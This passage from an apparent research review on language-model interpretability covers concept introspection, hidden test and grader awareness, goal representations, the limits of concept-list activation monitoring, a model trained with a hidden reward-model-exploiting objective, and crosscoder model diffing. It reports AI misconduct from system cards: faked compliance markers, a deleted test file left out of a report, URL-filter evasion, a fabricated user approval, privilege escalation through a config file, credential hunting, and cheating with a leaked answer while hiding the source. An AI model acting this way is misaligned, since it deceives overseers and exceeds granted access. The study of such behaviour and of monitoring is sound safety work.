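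Models may also detect more than they report. Earlier research found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. Removing this direction from Gemma-3-27B raised detection from 11% to 64%. False alarms rose to 7%, so some of the gain came from a greater tendency to say yes, but most of it did not. In a separate experiment, adding a single trained vector to the model raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not included in the vector's training, without meaningfully increasing false alarms.

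In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues found a similar gap in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They injected concepts only into the earlier part of the conversation and asked about them afterwards. The model almost always denied that anything had happened. But the logit lens, which converts activations at intermediate layers into scores for the next token, showed clear signs that the model had detected the injection, though these faded in the final layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw the same pattern in their much larger models. When these models answered "no" despite an injection, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection.

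Giving the Qwen model accurate information about how introspection might work raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39%. A post about the paper, *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, reports similar shifts from incorrect explanations and from poetic passages about resonance and echoes. So the prompt may work by making "yes" seem a more acceptable answer, which lets a signal that was already there affect the output, and probably not by teaching the model how to introspect. False alarms rose only slightly, which supports the explanation that a signal was already there, because a prompt that simply encouraged "yes" should also have encouraged it in trials without an injection.

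Still smaller models can be trained directly to report injected concepts. Researchers fine-tuned a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters to do this, and it learned to name some concepts that had not appeared in its training. Its score on new concepts was only 7.5 percentage points lower than on familiar ones, so it had done more than memorize the directions it was trained on. The result shows that 7 billion parameters are enough for the behaviour, but not that the model represents its own states. Because the model was trained specifically for this task, the result is also little evidence of what models learn without such training.

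There is some evidence that size helps. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best among the Claude models, and Macar and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B detected injections more often than Gemma-3-27B. When they required answers in a rigid format, detection fell in Gemma but not in Qwen, which they take as a sign that the ability is more robust in larger models. But these models also differ in their training, and Llama 3.1 405B did worse than the smaller Qwen3-235B in Lederman and Mahowald's tests. Researchers could test the effect of size more clearly by training several sizes of one model family in the same way, using the same close controls for each, and measuring the signal in the middle layers as well as the answers. Without the middle-layer measurement, they could mistake a small model's tendency to answer "no" for a missing ability, as they would have with the Qwen model that reported an injection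 in only 0.3% of trials.

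## Internal representations of tests, graders and goals

Language models can also represent facts about their situation. A model's activations might encode that a conversation is a test, how someone will score the answer, or what result a long task should produce. Safety researchers want to detect all three because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test or a grader may behave worse in ordinary use, and a model with a goal of its own might pursue it in any setting.

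### Three representations in one example

During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, Python or scripts. It used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it defined a variable, No_macro_used=True, that did nothing. Anthropic describes the case in the model's system card, a report on its pre-release tests.

The model could have represented the exercise as artificial, which would be evaluation awareness. It could have represented a checker that would look for signs of macros, which would be grader awareness. It could also have represented the finished task as an outcome and chosen steps to reach it, which would be a goal. A model can have one of these without the others. For example, it may recognise a famous exam question as a test without representing how anyone will mark it.

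A representation of being tested should be active during tests, even when the text never mentions one, and mostly inactive in similar real use. A representation of a grader has to include information about what earns a good score. If researchers change that information but keep the task the same, the output should move towards whatever the model now represents as rewarded.

Showing that a model represents a goal is harder than showing that it has planned a word. When Claude plans to end a line with "rabbit", it plans one specific output, and the plan ends once the word is written. Many different outputs could achieve the same goal, so a goal representation should last over many steps, lead to different actions in different circumstances, and still guide the model when its first approach fails. If researchers replaced it with another goal, the later actions should all change to suit the new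 one.

### Unspoken test awareness in Claude

One of Anthropic's safety tests examines whether a model will resort to blackmail after learning that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In a run described by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the scenario might be a test. But the NLA's description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

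To measure how common this is, the researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript and used the NLA to describe the activation at each one. Another model then classified whether each description referred to a test, and its classifications matched the researchers' on 97% of 186 examples. The researchers counted a transcript as test-aware if any of its 50 descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts were test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. It did so in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail evaluation.

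The any-of-50 rule makes false alarms add up. If the method wrongly flags a single token with probability $q$, it wrongly flags a transcript with probability

$$1-(1-q)^{50},$$

which is already about 5% when $q$ is one in a thousand. The researchers therefore needed to know how often the method flags ordinary use. It flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. They treat this 4% as a rough noise level. With so few transcripts, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation only slightly above 5% may not differ from ordinary use.

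Anthropic ran a larger comparison on Mythos Preview. After removing scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation, it found that the model was aware of being tested, mostly without saying so, in 7.6% of its turns in automated safety audits. Another 9.4% showed ambiguous signs of awareness. In internal coding work, Anthropic found awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%. Audits cover more dramatic subjects than coding does, which might explain some of the gap. The Opus study partly addressed this by including real user traffic flagged for harmful content or attempts to get round the model's safeguards, and awareness was low there too.

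Nobody can observe directly whether a model represents a situation as a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the method with three manipulations that should change the answer:

- They compared evaluations with ordinary use, as above.
- They steered the model towards or away from a direction for being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, measured awareness rose or fell as expected.
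- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for instance, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

Steering is the least informative of these checks. The researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may have just described what they added. The realistic rewrites avoid this problem, but they also remove the exam format, and an NLA might mention tests just because a question looks like an exam. Some descriptions named the benchmark. The checks show that the method responds to test-like situations, but the method doesn't measure the probability the model assigns to being tested. On the blackmail evaluation, it detected less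 awareness than the model stated openly, apparently because 50 tokens were too few to catch a short remark in a long answer.

Other methods don't agree well with NLAs. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic compared NLAs with probes and with asking the model afterwards how likely the transcript was to be a test. All three measures were higher for more suspicious scenarios, but the correlations between them were small. When auditors built scenarios from real coding sessions, the scenarios scored about as realistic as real use on the probes, but clearly not on the other two measures. "Evaluation awareness" may therefore cover several different representations, or some of the measures may be poor.

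### Whether test awareness changes behaviour

Detecting a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless. To check whether an early version of Mythos Preview did, Anthropic suppressed three directions related to testing and observation. The model talked less about being tested and misbehaved moderately more, mostly by cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it. It still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without any steering.

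The effect was less clear in Mythos 5, which Anthropic steered a tenth as strongly. Only one of the three directions, taken from prompts about an agent that acts differently when someone is watching, both reduced talk of tests and increased misbehaviour. Control directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, had "comparable or smaller" effects on misbehaviour. Some of the change may therefore come from steering itself, whatever the direction.

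In the transcripts with the largest effects, the model often identified a problem with the request in its reasoning and then went ahead anyway. Anthropic suggests that test awareness may do more to make the model act on its concerns than to make it notice them. If so, tests would overstate how often the model acts on such concerns in ordinary use.

Better test design may not completely remove the problem. An auditor would struggle to make it seem normal for an AI agent to find a note from an earlier copy of itself explaining how to escape. Anthropic points out that such a situation might look like a test even if it were real, in which case the test would still be a fair guide to behaviour. Anthropic has no comparable real cases to check this against.

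### Small open models can tell test questions from ordinary requests

Two studies of evaluation awareness in open models reported different results on whether it grows with model size. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) studied 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They built a probe for each layer from 203 pairs of prompts about testing and deployment. They tried the probes on 400 other prompts, some from tests and some resembling ordinary requests, such as one for a lecture on project planning. The best probe's score rose with model size, roughly along a power law, which they argue makes it possible to forecast evaluation awareness in larger models.

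The trend rests on few model sizes per family, and three of the four families had only one or two. It also excludes the Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size, because their training data was suspected to include the test questions.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used nearly the same method on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen. The models could not complete the test questions from their openings, and the text was less predictable to them than similar text from the same benchmark, which is evidence against simple memorisation. Manek also asked each model whether each prompt came from a test. In the table, a probe score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

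| Model | Best probe score | Position of the best layer (0 = start, 1 = end) | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.71 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.79 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.69 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.75 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.73 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.66 | 0.98 | 61% |
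| Gemma 2 27B | 0.59 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.87 | 0.38 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 0.43 | 52% |

A model with 1 billion parameters had the highest probe score, although it gave a usable answer to the direct question only 60% of the time. In Gemma 2, the score fell as the models got larger. With 400 prompts, each score has a random error of about 0.03, so the small differences within Qwen could be chance. The fall in Gemma 2 is too large to be chance. These results are hard to reconcile with a power law that holds for every model family.

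So small models have information that separates these test prompts from ordinary requests, but it is much less clear that they represent being tested. Manek suggests that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly and therefore make it available in earlier layers. But in the two largest Qwen models, probes work best at the first or second layer, where the model has hardly begun to combine information from different words. A probe there is more likely to be detecting vocabulary or formatting, much as Klein's service probe detected praise for the food.

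Both studies used probes without intervening on the models, so neither shows that any of these models uses the information. Their results also can't be compared directly with those from Claude, which come from long conversations and coding tasks. A fairer comparison would use matched pairs of realistic prompts on models of every size, then suppress the direction and test whether each model's behaviour changes.

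### Representations of a grader

In the No_macro_used case, the NLA described the variable as a "compliance marker" and a trick to get past automatic checks. It also described what the grader probably looked for, though the model wrote nothing about grading. In a second case, Mythos Preview had to fix five failing software tests without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't mention the deletion in its report. The descriptions for about 10% of the tokens referred to a grader, and some expressed worry about a penalty for deleting tests. The instructions in this case mentioned a reward, so the model had been told that its work would be scored.

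Anthropic calls such cases rare. It did not test whether the representation of a grader caused either action, and the model might have written the false marker because similar code in its training data contained such markers. Sparse autoencoders gave partial support in the second case, where a feature for knowingly breaking rules became active as the model deleted the file. The researchers found no feature for a grader, but they suspect their dictionary was too small to include one.

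Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a causal test on Opus 4.6 with a much simpler task. The user asks for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains a line of code that gives a reward of 0.2 for even numbers and nothing for odd ones. The model always gives an odd number when that line is absent, but when it is present, the model nearly always gives an even number and never mentions the reward.

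As with the couplet, the researchers edited the NLA's description and steered with the result. This time they worked at the last character of the reward code and changed mentions of reward to penalty. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than with a random steering vector. It still always answered with a number.

This is better evidence than the couplet in one respect. In the couplet, steering might simply have made the edited word, "mouse", more likely. Here the edit concerned only whether even numbers earned a reward or a penalty, and the model still had to work out which number to give. This suggests that the model represents what is rewarded and uses that to choose its answer. But the behaviour was brittle, and the prompt stated the scoring rule, which the model would have had to infer in the No_macro_used case.

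### How common grader awareness is in training

The June 2026 system card measures grader awareness in an unreleased version of Mythos 5 across Anthropic's coding exercises. Anthropic again sampled 50 tokens from each transcript. Where descriptions mentioned a grader, Claude judged whether the awareness was "nominal" (the model merely represented that a grader exists) or "exploitative" (the model considered how the grader would interpret its actions).

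Both kinds were more common in exercises that Anthropic had classified as high-risk for grader exploitation, and the exploitative kind occurred almost only in those exercises. Anthropic charts the rates but gives no figures in the text. A summary by the company Digital Applied (2026) puts them at about 24% of training episodes in the high-risk exercises, with 6% exploitative. These figures are second-hand and may be imprecise.

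Probes supported the NLA results, giving higher scores to the transcripts that the NLA had marked as grader-aware. Sparse autoencoders again produced nothing usable. Nominal and exploitative awareness both increased during training in the high-risk exercises, but nominal awareness increased more.

Anthropic then suppressed directions for grader awareness in a sample of these exercises. The model less often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, or said that it had followed the instructions. It also received less reward for its behaviour. Its code seemed to change little, although Anthropic did not measure this. Grader awareness therefore seems to affect how the model presents its work, at least in these exercises.

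Grader awareness is only one cause of that style. When Anthropic rewrote the prompts to look more like real use, the same habits became less common, but measured grader awareness fell only modestly. In real internal coding work, grader awareness was low. A model might therefore learn some habits for its grader that it doesn't carry over into ordinary use. These habits were mostly stylistic, and Anthropic found no sign of serious harm to the model's alignment, but the same process could affect behaviour that matters more.

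Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports how often the model openly mentions a grader during training when the prompt hasn't described one. At the start of reinforcement learning, most of the long coding episodes contained such a mention. The rate then stayed fairly constant when Anthropic analysed long and short episodes separately. The June card found that awareness increased, but the two results are compatible because the cards cover different models and the June result was mainly about unspoken awareness. Mentions are more common in long episodes, so if episodes get longer during training, the overall rate can rise without any change in the model.

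Awareness was less common in exercises meant to teach good behaviour, at around 5% by the end of training. Anthropic considers it more worrying there, because a model that represents the grader might learn to satisfy the grader without learning the behaviour. Unspoken awareness also appeared outside training. In one audit, an early version of Mythos 5.1 supported a lonely user well over many simulated months, while the NLA described the conversation as a "reward-model scoring example".

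These measurements all come from large Claude models, so they don't show whether grader awareness is absent from smaller models. The odd-number experiment would be a good first test of smaller models because it needs only a short prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released NLAs for several open models. If a small model ignored the reward line, researchers would also need to check whether it had understood the code.

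### Evidence about goals

The clearest evidence of planning towards an outcome comes from networks that play games. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the neural network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero without the program's usual search through possible moves. A probe could read the best move two turns ahead, and patching the network's activations at the squares involved in later moves disrupted its choice of first move. Thomas Bush and colleagues later found representations of planned box routes in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Changing these representations made the network follow a different route.

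These networks represent a route to an outcome, but they may not need to represent the outcome as a goal. Leela's objective is always to win, so training can build that objective into how it evaluates every position. A language model agent gets a different task from each user and has to keep track of it somehow, so it is a better place to look for a goal that researchers could change.

Some of Claude's behaviour looks goal-directed. In one audit, Mythos 5 needed figures from a website, but its instructions banned direct internet access and a filter blocked its first attempt. It said it was just checking the connection, then split the address into fragments that the filter would not recognise. The NLA's description of this was "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". A model with a goal would be expected to find another route when the first is blocked. But the description covers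 only the immediate trick, not its intended outcome, and the model could also have learned a general habit of rewording commands that fail.

Anthropic found similar cases in internal use of Fable 5.1, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. In one, the model needed a user's approval before deleting something, and it supplied a quotation that the user had never written. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic based this judgment on what the model did and wrote, but a model with a different goal could behave the same way as long as the same actions served both goals.

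The system cards therefore show very little about how Claude represents goals. The closest case is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers deliberately trained to pursue a hidden objective. NLA descriptions of its activations mention the biases it had learned to exploit, but finding a concept in the activations doesn't show that the concept guides a long series of actions.

A convincing experiment would give an agent a task with several possible routes, find its representation of the intended outcome, and partway through replace it with a representation of a different outcome. If the agent then took a series of different steps that all suited the new outcome, including after an obstacle, the representation would be functioning as a goal. Anthropic's analyses include no such experiment and no comparison of goal representations across model sizes. Such a comparison would need tasks that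 the small models can finish, because researchers can't tell whether a goal lasts if the agent gets stuck after two steps.

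## Why watching for known concepts misses new ones

Researchers knew to look for evaluation awareness partly because Claude models sometimes wrote that a scenario looked like a test. That gave them a reason to check for the same suspicion when the models didn't mention it. If no model has put a concept into words and no researcher has thought of it, there is no such clue. The argument that monitoring can miss these concepts has three premises and a conclusion:

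1. Researchers who monitor a model's activations check them against a list of concepts.
2. The list comes from human vocabulary and from what researchers have seen in earlier models.
3. A larger model may rely on a concept that is not on the list.
4. Therefore, even when none of the listed concepts is active, the model may be relying on something that researchers would want to know about.

The conclusion is only that watching for known concepts could miss a new one. How much this matters depends on how often dangerous behaviour would involve a concept that isn't being watched for, and that frequency is the most disputed part of the argument.

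### A list in use during training

The first premise is fairly accurate for at least one important case. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how Anthropic monitored the model during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers started with concepts that worried them, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend). They used pairs of contrasting texts, built by an automated system, to find features matching these concepts in a sparse autoencoder. They also added features they had noticed while studying individual transcripts.

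They then regularly sampled training transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation. They flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the researchers removed groups where the feature was active for a mundane reason, such as deception appearing in the text given to the model or in a story it wrote. The researchers read the most worrying groups themselves.

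Watching for known concepts caught some problems. In one transcript, Mythos Preview had a task in a web browser, decided that its tools weren't enough, and used the computer's application finder to run shell commands. Features for snooping and for bypassing security became active. In another, it searched for files about scoring and found the grading criteria while a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active. In a third, a bug had left it without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt became active. Emptying the files was a valid solution, but the researchers worried that rewarding the model for something it represented as wrong could make it more willing to break rules elsewhere.

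The researchers kept adding to this list, but the additions came from transcripts that their investigations had already brought up, so somebody first needed a reason to look at those transcripts.

A more serious objection is that natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need a list of known concepts. The main obstacle to relying on them is the compute they require. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so running one on every token of a large training run is not feasible. Sparse autoencoders and probes might require little enough compute for that. Researchers can use NLAs on samples, but for now continuous monitoring has to rely mostly on lists.

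### Where the concepts on the list come from

In the simplest case, researchers write the list themselves. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes on seven open models for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. For each concept, they generated thousands of pairs of short, similarly structured texts in which only one text contained the concept. Researchers can reuse these texts on any later model. The team prefers this method to sparse autoencoders, which don't let researchers choose the concepts and take a lot of compute to train for every new model.

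Probing for a chosen concept is useful when researchers already know what they are worried about. If they want to know whether a new model represents deception, building a probe for deception is easier and more direct than hoping that a dictionary contains the right feature. But if they reuse the same list of concepts for the next model, the list can include a concept that first appears in that model only if someone guessed it in advance.

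Sparse autoencoders learn features from the model's own activations, so they may learn features for concepts that researchers didn't anticipate. Monitoring can still miss those concepts because researchers choose which features to watch. For Mythos Preview, researchers mostly started with a concept and looked for a matching feature, so the autoencoder could have learned a feature that matched none of their concepts without it being monitored. Researchers who start from the features still have to work out what each one means, and they are unlikely to monitor one they can't name.

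Human vocabulary might still be enough if larger models represent the world more as people do. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence that they do in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They built more than 33,000 human concepts into their models and trained the models to use them. As training computation increased roughly a thousandfold, the models predicted the concepts more accurately, relied on them for more of each prediction, and represented them in ways that better matched their labels.

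However, these models were explicitly trained to use human concepts. The usual training on text doesn't require this, so the result provides little evidence about whether Claude's concepts become more human-like as Claude gets larger. The design also includes a separate channel for unknown concepts, because a fixed library can't cover everything. The work supports building models differently more than it supports relying on a human list of concepts for a model built in the usual way. The loss in performance may be acceptable, since the 8-billion-parameter version came, on average, within about 10% of the benchmark scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

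### How a concept can escape the monitor

The list may have no entry for the concept. For example, researchers could not find a grader feature in the sparse autoencoder for Mythos Preview, so they could not have used it to monitor grader awareness even if they had thought to. Rare concepts are especially likely to be missing.

An entry on the list can also stop matching its label. Anthropic trained its autoencoder for Mythos Preview on one snapshot of the model, and found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training. This made it hard to attribute a change in behaviour to a feature becoming more or less active.

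Even at one point in training, a single feature can affect behaviour in two ways. In one session, a user asked Mythos Preview to sign and upload a code change. The model didn't have the credentials it needed, so it searched another program's memory for them. When researchers weakened a feature for "unsafe and risky code", the model worked on the task by ordinary means. When they strengthened the feature, the model also searched for credentials less, but because it often called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made the model misbehave more, and further strengthening made it refuse. A high reading on such a feature could therefore come before either misconduct or a refusal.

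A monitor can also miss a familiar feature in a new role. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning features seem to represent just the planned word, so someone watching for a "planning" feature might see nothing while the model planned a rhyme. Someone who saw a "rabbit" feature become active would reasonably assume that the text was about rabbits. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is typically active just before the word "Austin" but makes the model less likely to write it. A researcher who named this feature from the texts where it is active would probably think it had the opposite effect.

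An example from Mythos Preview matters more for safety. Anthropic studied destructive actions, such as deleting files that the user had not asked the model to delete. Steering an early version towards calm emotions like "peaceful" and "relaxed" made these actions more common, while steering towards frustration or paranoia made them less common, apparently because the model deliberated more before acting. The researchers called this result "somewhat unexpected". They had put distress on their list, but few people would have thought to treat calm as a warning sign.

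Finally, the concept may be in a part of the activations that the tool doesn't reproduce. The error nodes in an attribution graph at least show how large this part is, but feature-based monitoring leaves it out, along with any layer the autoencoder doesn't read. The choice of layer was crucial in an experiment on a model with a hidden objective.

### The model with a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the mistakes of reward models, which score a model's answers during training in place of human judges. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as preferring recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide what it was doing.

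The model also became more likely to act on the biases it had read about but never practised, such as a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Learning 47 separate habits would not explain this, so the model seems to have learned a more general objective of doing whatever it had read that reward models like.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for this general concept using a transcoder whose training text included the invented study. The clearest one was active in all 100 short chats they tried, whatever the topic, but in only one of the 100 when the chat format was removed. These features also affected the model's output. In one test, after listing some top law schools, the model told the user to vote or to call 9-1-1 in 49 of 50 completions. Suppressing the features reduced this to 3 in 50.

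A feature like this would be hard to catch with the rule used for Mythos Preview, which flags transcripts where a feature is unusually active. If the calibration set came from the same model, a feature that was about equally active in every chat would not make any chat stand out.

The transcoder was also trained on text that described the concept researchers were looking for, an advantage they can't count on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder and an NLA on generic text that never mentioned the study. Both read a layer just before the model's midpoint, where the earlier work had located the concept. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model with different combinations of tools in different runs. A run succeeded if the agent's report established that the model had learned that its odd habits were documented biases of reward models.

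| Tool | Did its training text mention the study? | Layers it reads | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | Yes | All | The general concept of reward-model biases |
| Sparse autoencoder | No | Just before the midpoint | Single biases, such as chocolate in recipes |
| NLA | No | Just before the midpoint | The general concept, sometimes with the Oxford study by name |
| NLA | No | Two thirds of the way through | Single biases, but not the general concept |

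Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the model's training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs when they had natural language autoencoders (NLAs), and in less than 3% when they did not, even with other interpretability tools. The NLAs mainly helped agents connect a habit to the general concept, which the sparse autoencoder's separate features had not done. They did not help agents find significantly more individual habits.

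In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an earlier agent did much better on the same challenge, with a success rate of 42%. The results are not directly comparable, because that agent used a different model and software. Success in the earlier work also depended heavily on access to the training data. In the newer study, agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, often found the Oxford study almost immediately and hardly needed to look inside the model. But a real model's hidden objective may not come from any document that an auditor can find.

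The NLA had its own advantage because it started as a copy of the model under audit. Its parameters already contained knowledge of the study, even though its later training text never mentioned the study. It might have supplied the idea of reward-model biases from this knowledge, with only a hint of the idea in the activation. The result from the later layer suggests that this knowledge was not enough. If that NLA also started as a copy, it had the same knowledge but still mentioned only single biases. Auditors of a real model could have the same advantage, since they could also start from a copy. The advantage might be much smaller if the model had never read a description of its own objective, because the NLA would then have no ready-made name for that objective.

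Even the agents with NLAs failed at least 85% of the time. They also had to decide which descriptions to believe, because NLAs often invent details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that an NLA's value for oversight depends on whether a person can tell a true account of an activation from a false one. Telling them apart is probably harder when the true account describes something the person did not expect.

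The experiment used a single model in which the researchers had planted the concept. It is good evidence that a tool can find the parts of a hidden objective and miss what connects them, but it doesn't show that larger models develop such objectives on their own. A monitor that reads only one layer can also miss a concept that is easy to find in another. This may matter for the monitoring of Mythos Preview, which used an autoencoder about two thirds of the way through the model, the same relative depth at which the NLA missed the general concept in Haiku. But the two models may store such concepts at different depths, so this doesn't show that Anthropic missed anything.

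### Whether harmful behaviour needs new concepts

A sceptic can accept that larger models develop new concepts and still doubt that harmful behaviour depends on them. A highly capable model that deceives someone probably still represents deception. If so, watching for a few dozen familiar concepts might catch most harmful behaviour.

Some good evidence supports this view. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Haiku for "harmful requests" in general, which the model seems to have formed during fine-tuning. These features combine input from features the model had learned earlier for particular kinds of harm. Someone who knew only about the earlier features would still have seen them activate when a user made a harmful request.

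The system card for Mythos Preview describes a more elaborate case, in which an early version of the model needed to edit files but did not have permission. It found a way to put code into a configuration file so that the code would run with privileges the model wasn't supposed to have, and it designed the code to disable itself afterwards. Probably no one had thought to monitor for this trick, but Anthropic reports that features for backdoors, malware, strategic manipulation and concealment were active while the model planned and carried it out.

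Some structure in large models also appears in much smaller ones. Gemma 2 2B, like Haiku, has features for familiar names, so researchers who had studied only the small model would have had a useful idea of what to look for in the large one. But Gemma 2 2B, unlike Haiku, doesn't plan a rhyme at the line break.

These are good reasons to expect a list of known concepts to catch a lot. But we can't use the cases from Mythos Preview to estimate how much the list missed. The researchers found some of them because a listed feature was active, and they would have been less likely to find a case in which no listed feature was active.

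Recognising the parts of a new concept may not be enough either. A feature for chocolate in recipes is harmless. It becomes worrying only when someone realises that the objective behind it also leads the model to avoid telling people to see a doctor. Agents that had the separate features almost never made this connection. A list of known concepts is therefore probably most useful for detecting acts that people already have words for, such as lying, stealing or covering something up, and less useful for detecting a motive that connects many acts that each look innocent.

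### How reassuring a clean reading should be

Researchers treat the absence of worrying features as evidence, and sometimes they are right to. In another case in the same system card, Mythos Preview was told not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. No worrying features were active while it wrote the search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that this was an accident. After the answer appeared, features for cheating became strongly active. The model submitted the leaked value without saying where it came from, and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion.

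The features clearly could respond to cheating in that conversation, so their earlier inactivity is meaningful evidence about cheating. It would be much weaker evidence about a motive nobody had thought to look for.

A short calculation shows why. Let $p$ be the probability, before any monitoring, that a model has some dangerous tendency. Let $c$ be the probability that such a tendency would involve a listed concept, and let $d$ be the probability that the monitor detects that concept when it is involved. If there are no false alarms, then after a clean reading

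$$P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-cd)}{1-pcd}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 10% and $d$ is 90%. If every dangerous tendency would involve a listed concept, a clean reading lowers the probability of danger from 10% to 1.1%. If only half of them would, it lowers the probability to 5.8%. A perfect detector for the same list would lower it only to 5.3%, while a longer list that covered three quarters of dangerous tendencies would lower it to 3.5% with $d$ still at 90%. When the list covers only half, then, researchers gain more from finding what it omits than from detecting the listed concepts more accurately.

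Nobody knows the value of $c$ for a real model. Lindsey and colleagues say that if they found no problem using their own methods, this would probably justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed one. Researchers could roughly estimate $c$ by planting many different objectives in models and checking how many involve a concept on a list that other researchers wrote beforehand. The estimate would probably be too high, because people would have thought of both the planted objectives and the list.

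## Comparing two models to find what only one of them has

Programmers reviewing a new version of a program usually read a "diff", a list of the lines that changed, because rereading the whole program would take too long. Model diffing applies this idea to neural networks by comparing the internals of two models to find what differs. Researchers don't need to start with a list of concepts, because they can look for features that only one of the models has and then work out what those features mean.

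### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder compares two models by learning a single dictionary of features for both. Researchers could instead train a separate sparse autoencoder on each model and compare the two lists of features. However, two training runs can produce quite different features even on the same model, so many differences between the lists would not reflect differences between the models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced crosscoders in what they describe as a preliminary note, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*.

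Suppose a large model A and a small model B read the same message from a hotel guest, and their activations are $\mathbf{x}^A$ and $\mathbf{x}^B$. Each model has its own encoder. The crosscoder adds up what the two encoders produce and gets one activity level, $f_i$, for each feature. Each model also has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activation from the shared activity levels:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^A = \mathbf{b}^A + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^A, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^B = \mathbf{b}^B + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^B$$

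A "refund" feature can point in different directions in models A and B. It counts as the same feature because it is active on the same text in both. The two models can also have activations of different lengths, which matters when one model is much larger than the other.

If the small model has nothing that corresponds to a feature, the feature can't help to rebuild $\mathbf{x}^B$, and training should shrink $\mathbf{d}_i^B$ towards zero. Researchers measure this with the relative decoder norm:

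$$R_i = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^A\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^A\rVert+\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^B\rVert}$$

If the "refund" vectors have lengths 1.2 in the large model and 1.0 in the small one, $R$ is 1.2/2.2, or about 0.55, so both models share the feature. If a feature for invented complaints has lengths 1.9 and 0.1, $R$ is 0.95, so it belongs almost entirely to the large model. A value near 0 would mean a feature belongs almost entirely to the small model.

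Lindsey and colleagues, in their 2024 note, compared Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model it came from, using a crosscoder with 1 million features. The values of $R$ fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 features exclusive to each model and the rest shared. Most of the exclusive features were hard to interpret.

The relative norm can't detect a concept that both models have but use differently, because the feature's two vectors can still be equally long. In the Sonnet comparison, the two vectors for a shared feature almost always pointed in the same direction. They didn't for a few thousand features, and the researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model was using existing concepts in new ways. Comparing directions works here only because a model and its fine-tuned version have roughly the same coordinates. It would reveal nothing for a small and a large model, which don't share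 coordinates.

### Why training favours shared features

The original crosscoder minimises the reconstruction error for both models plus a penalty for feature activity:

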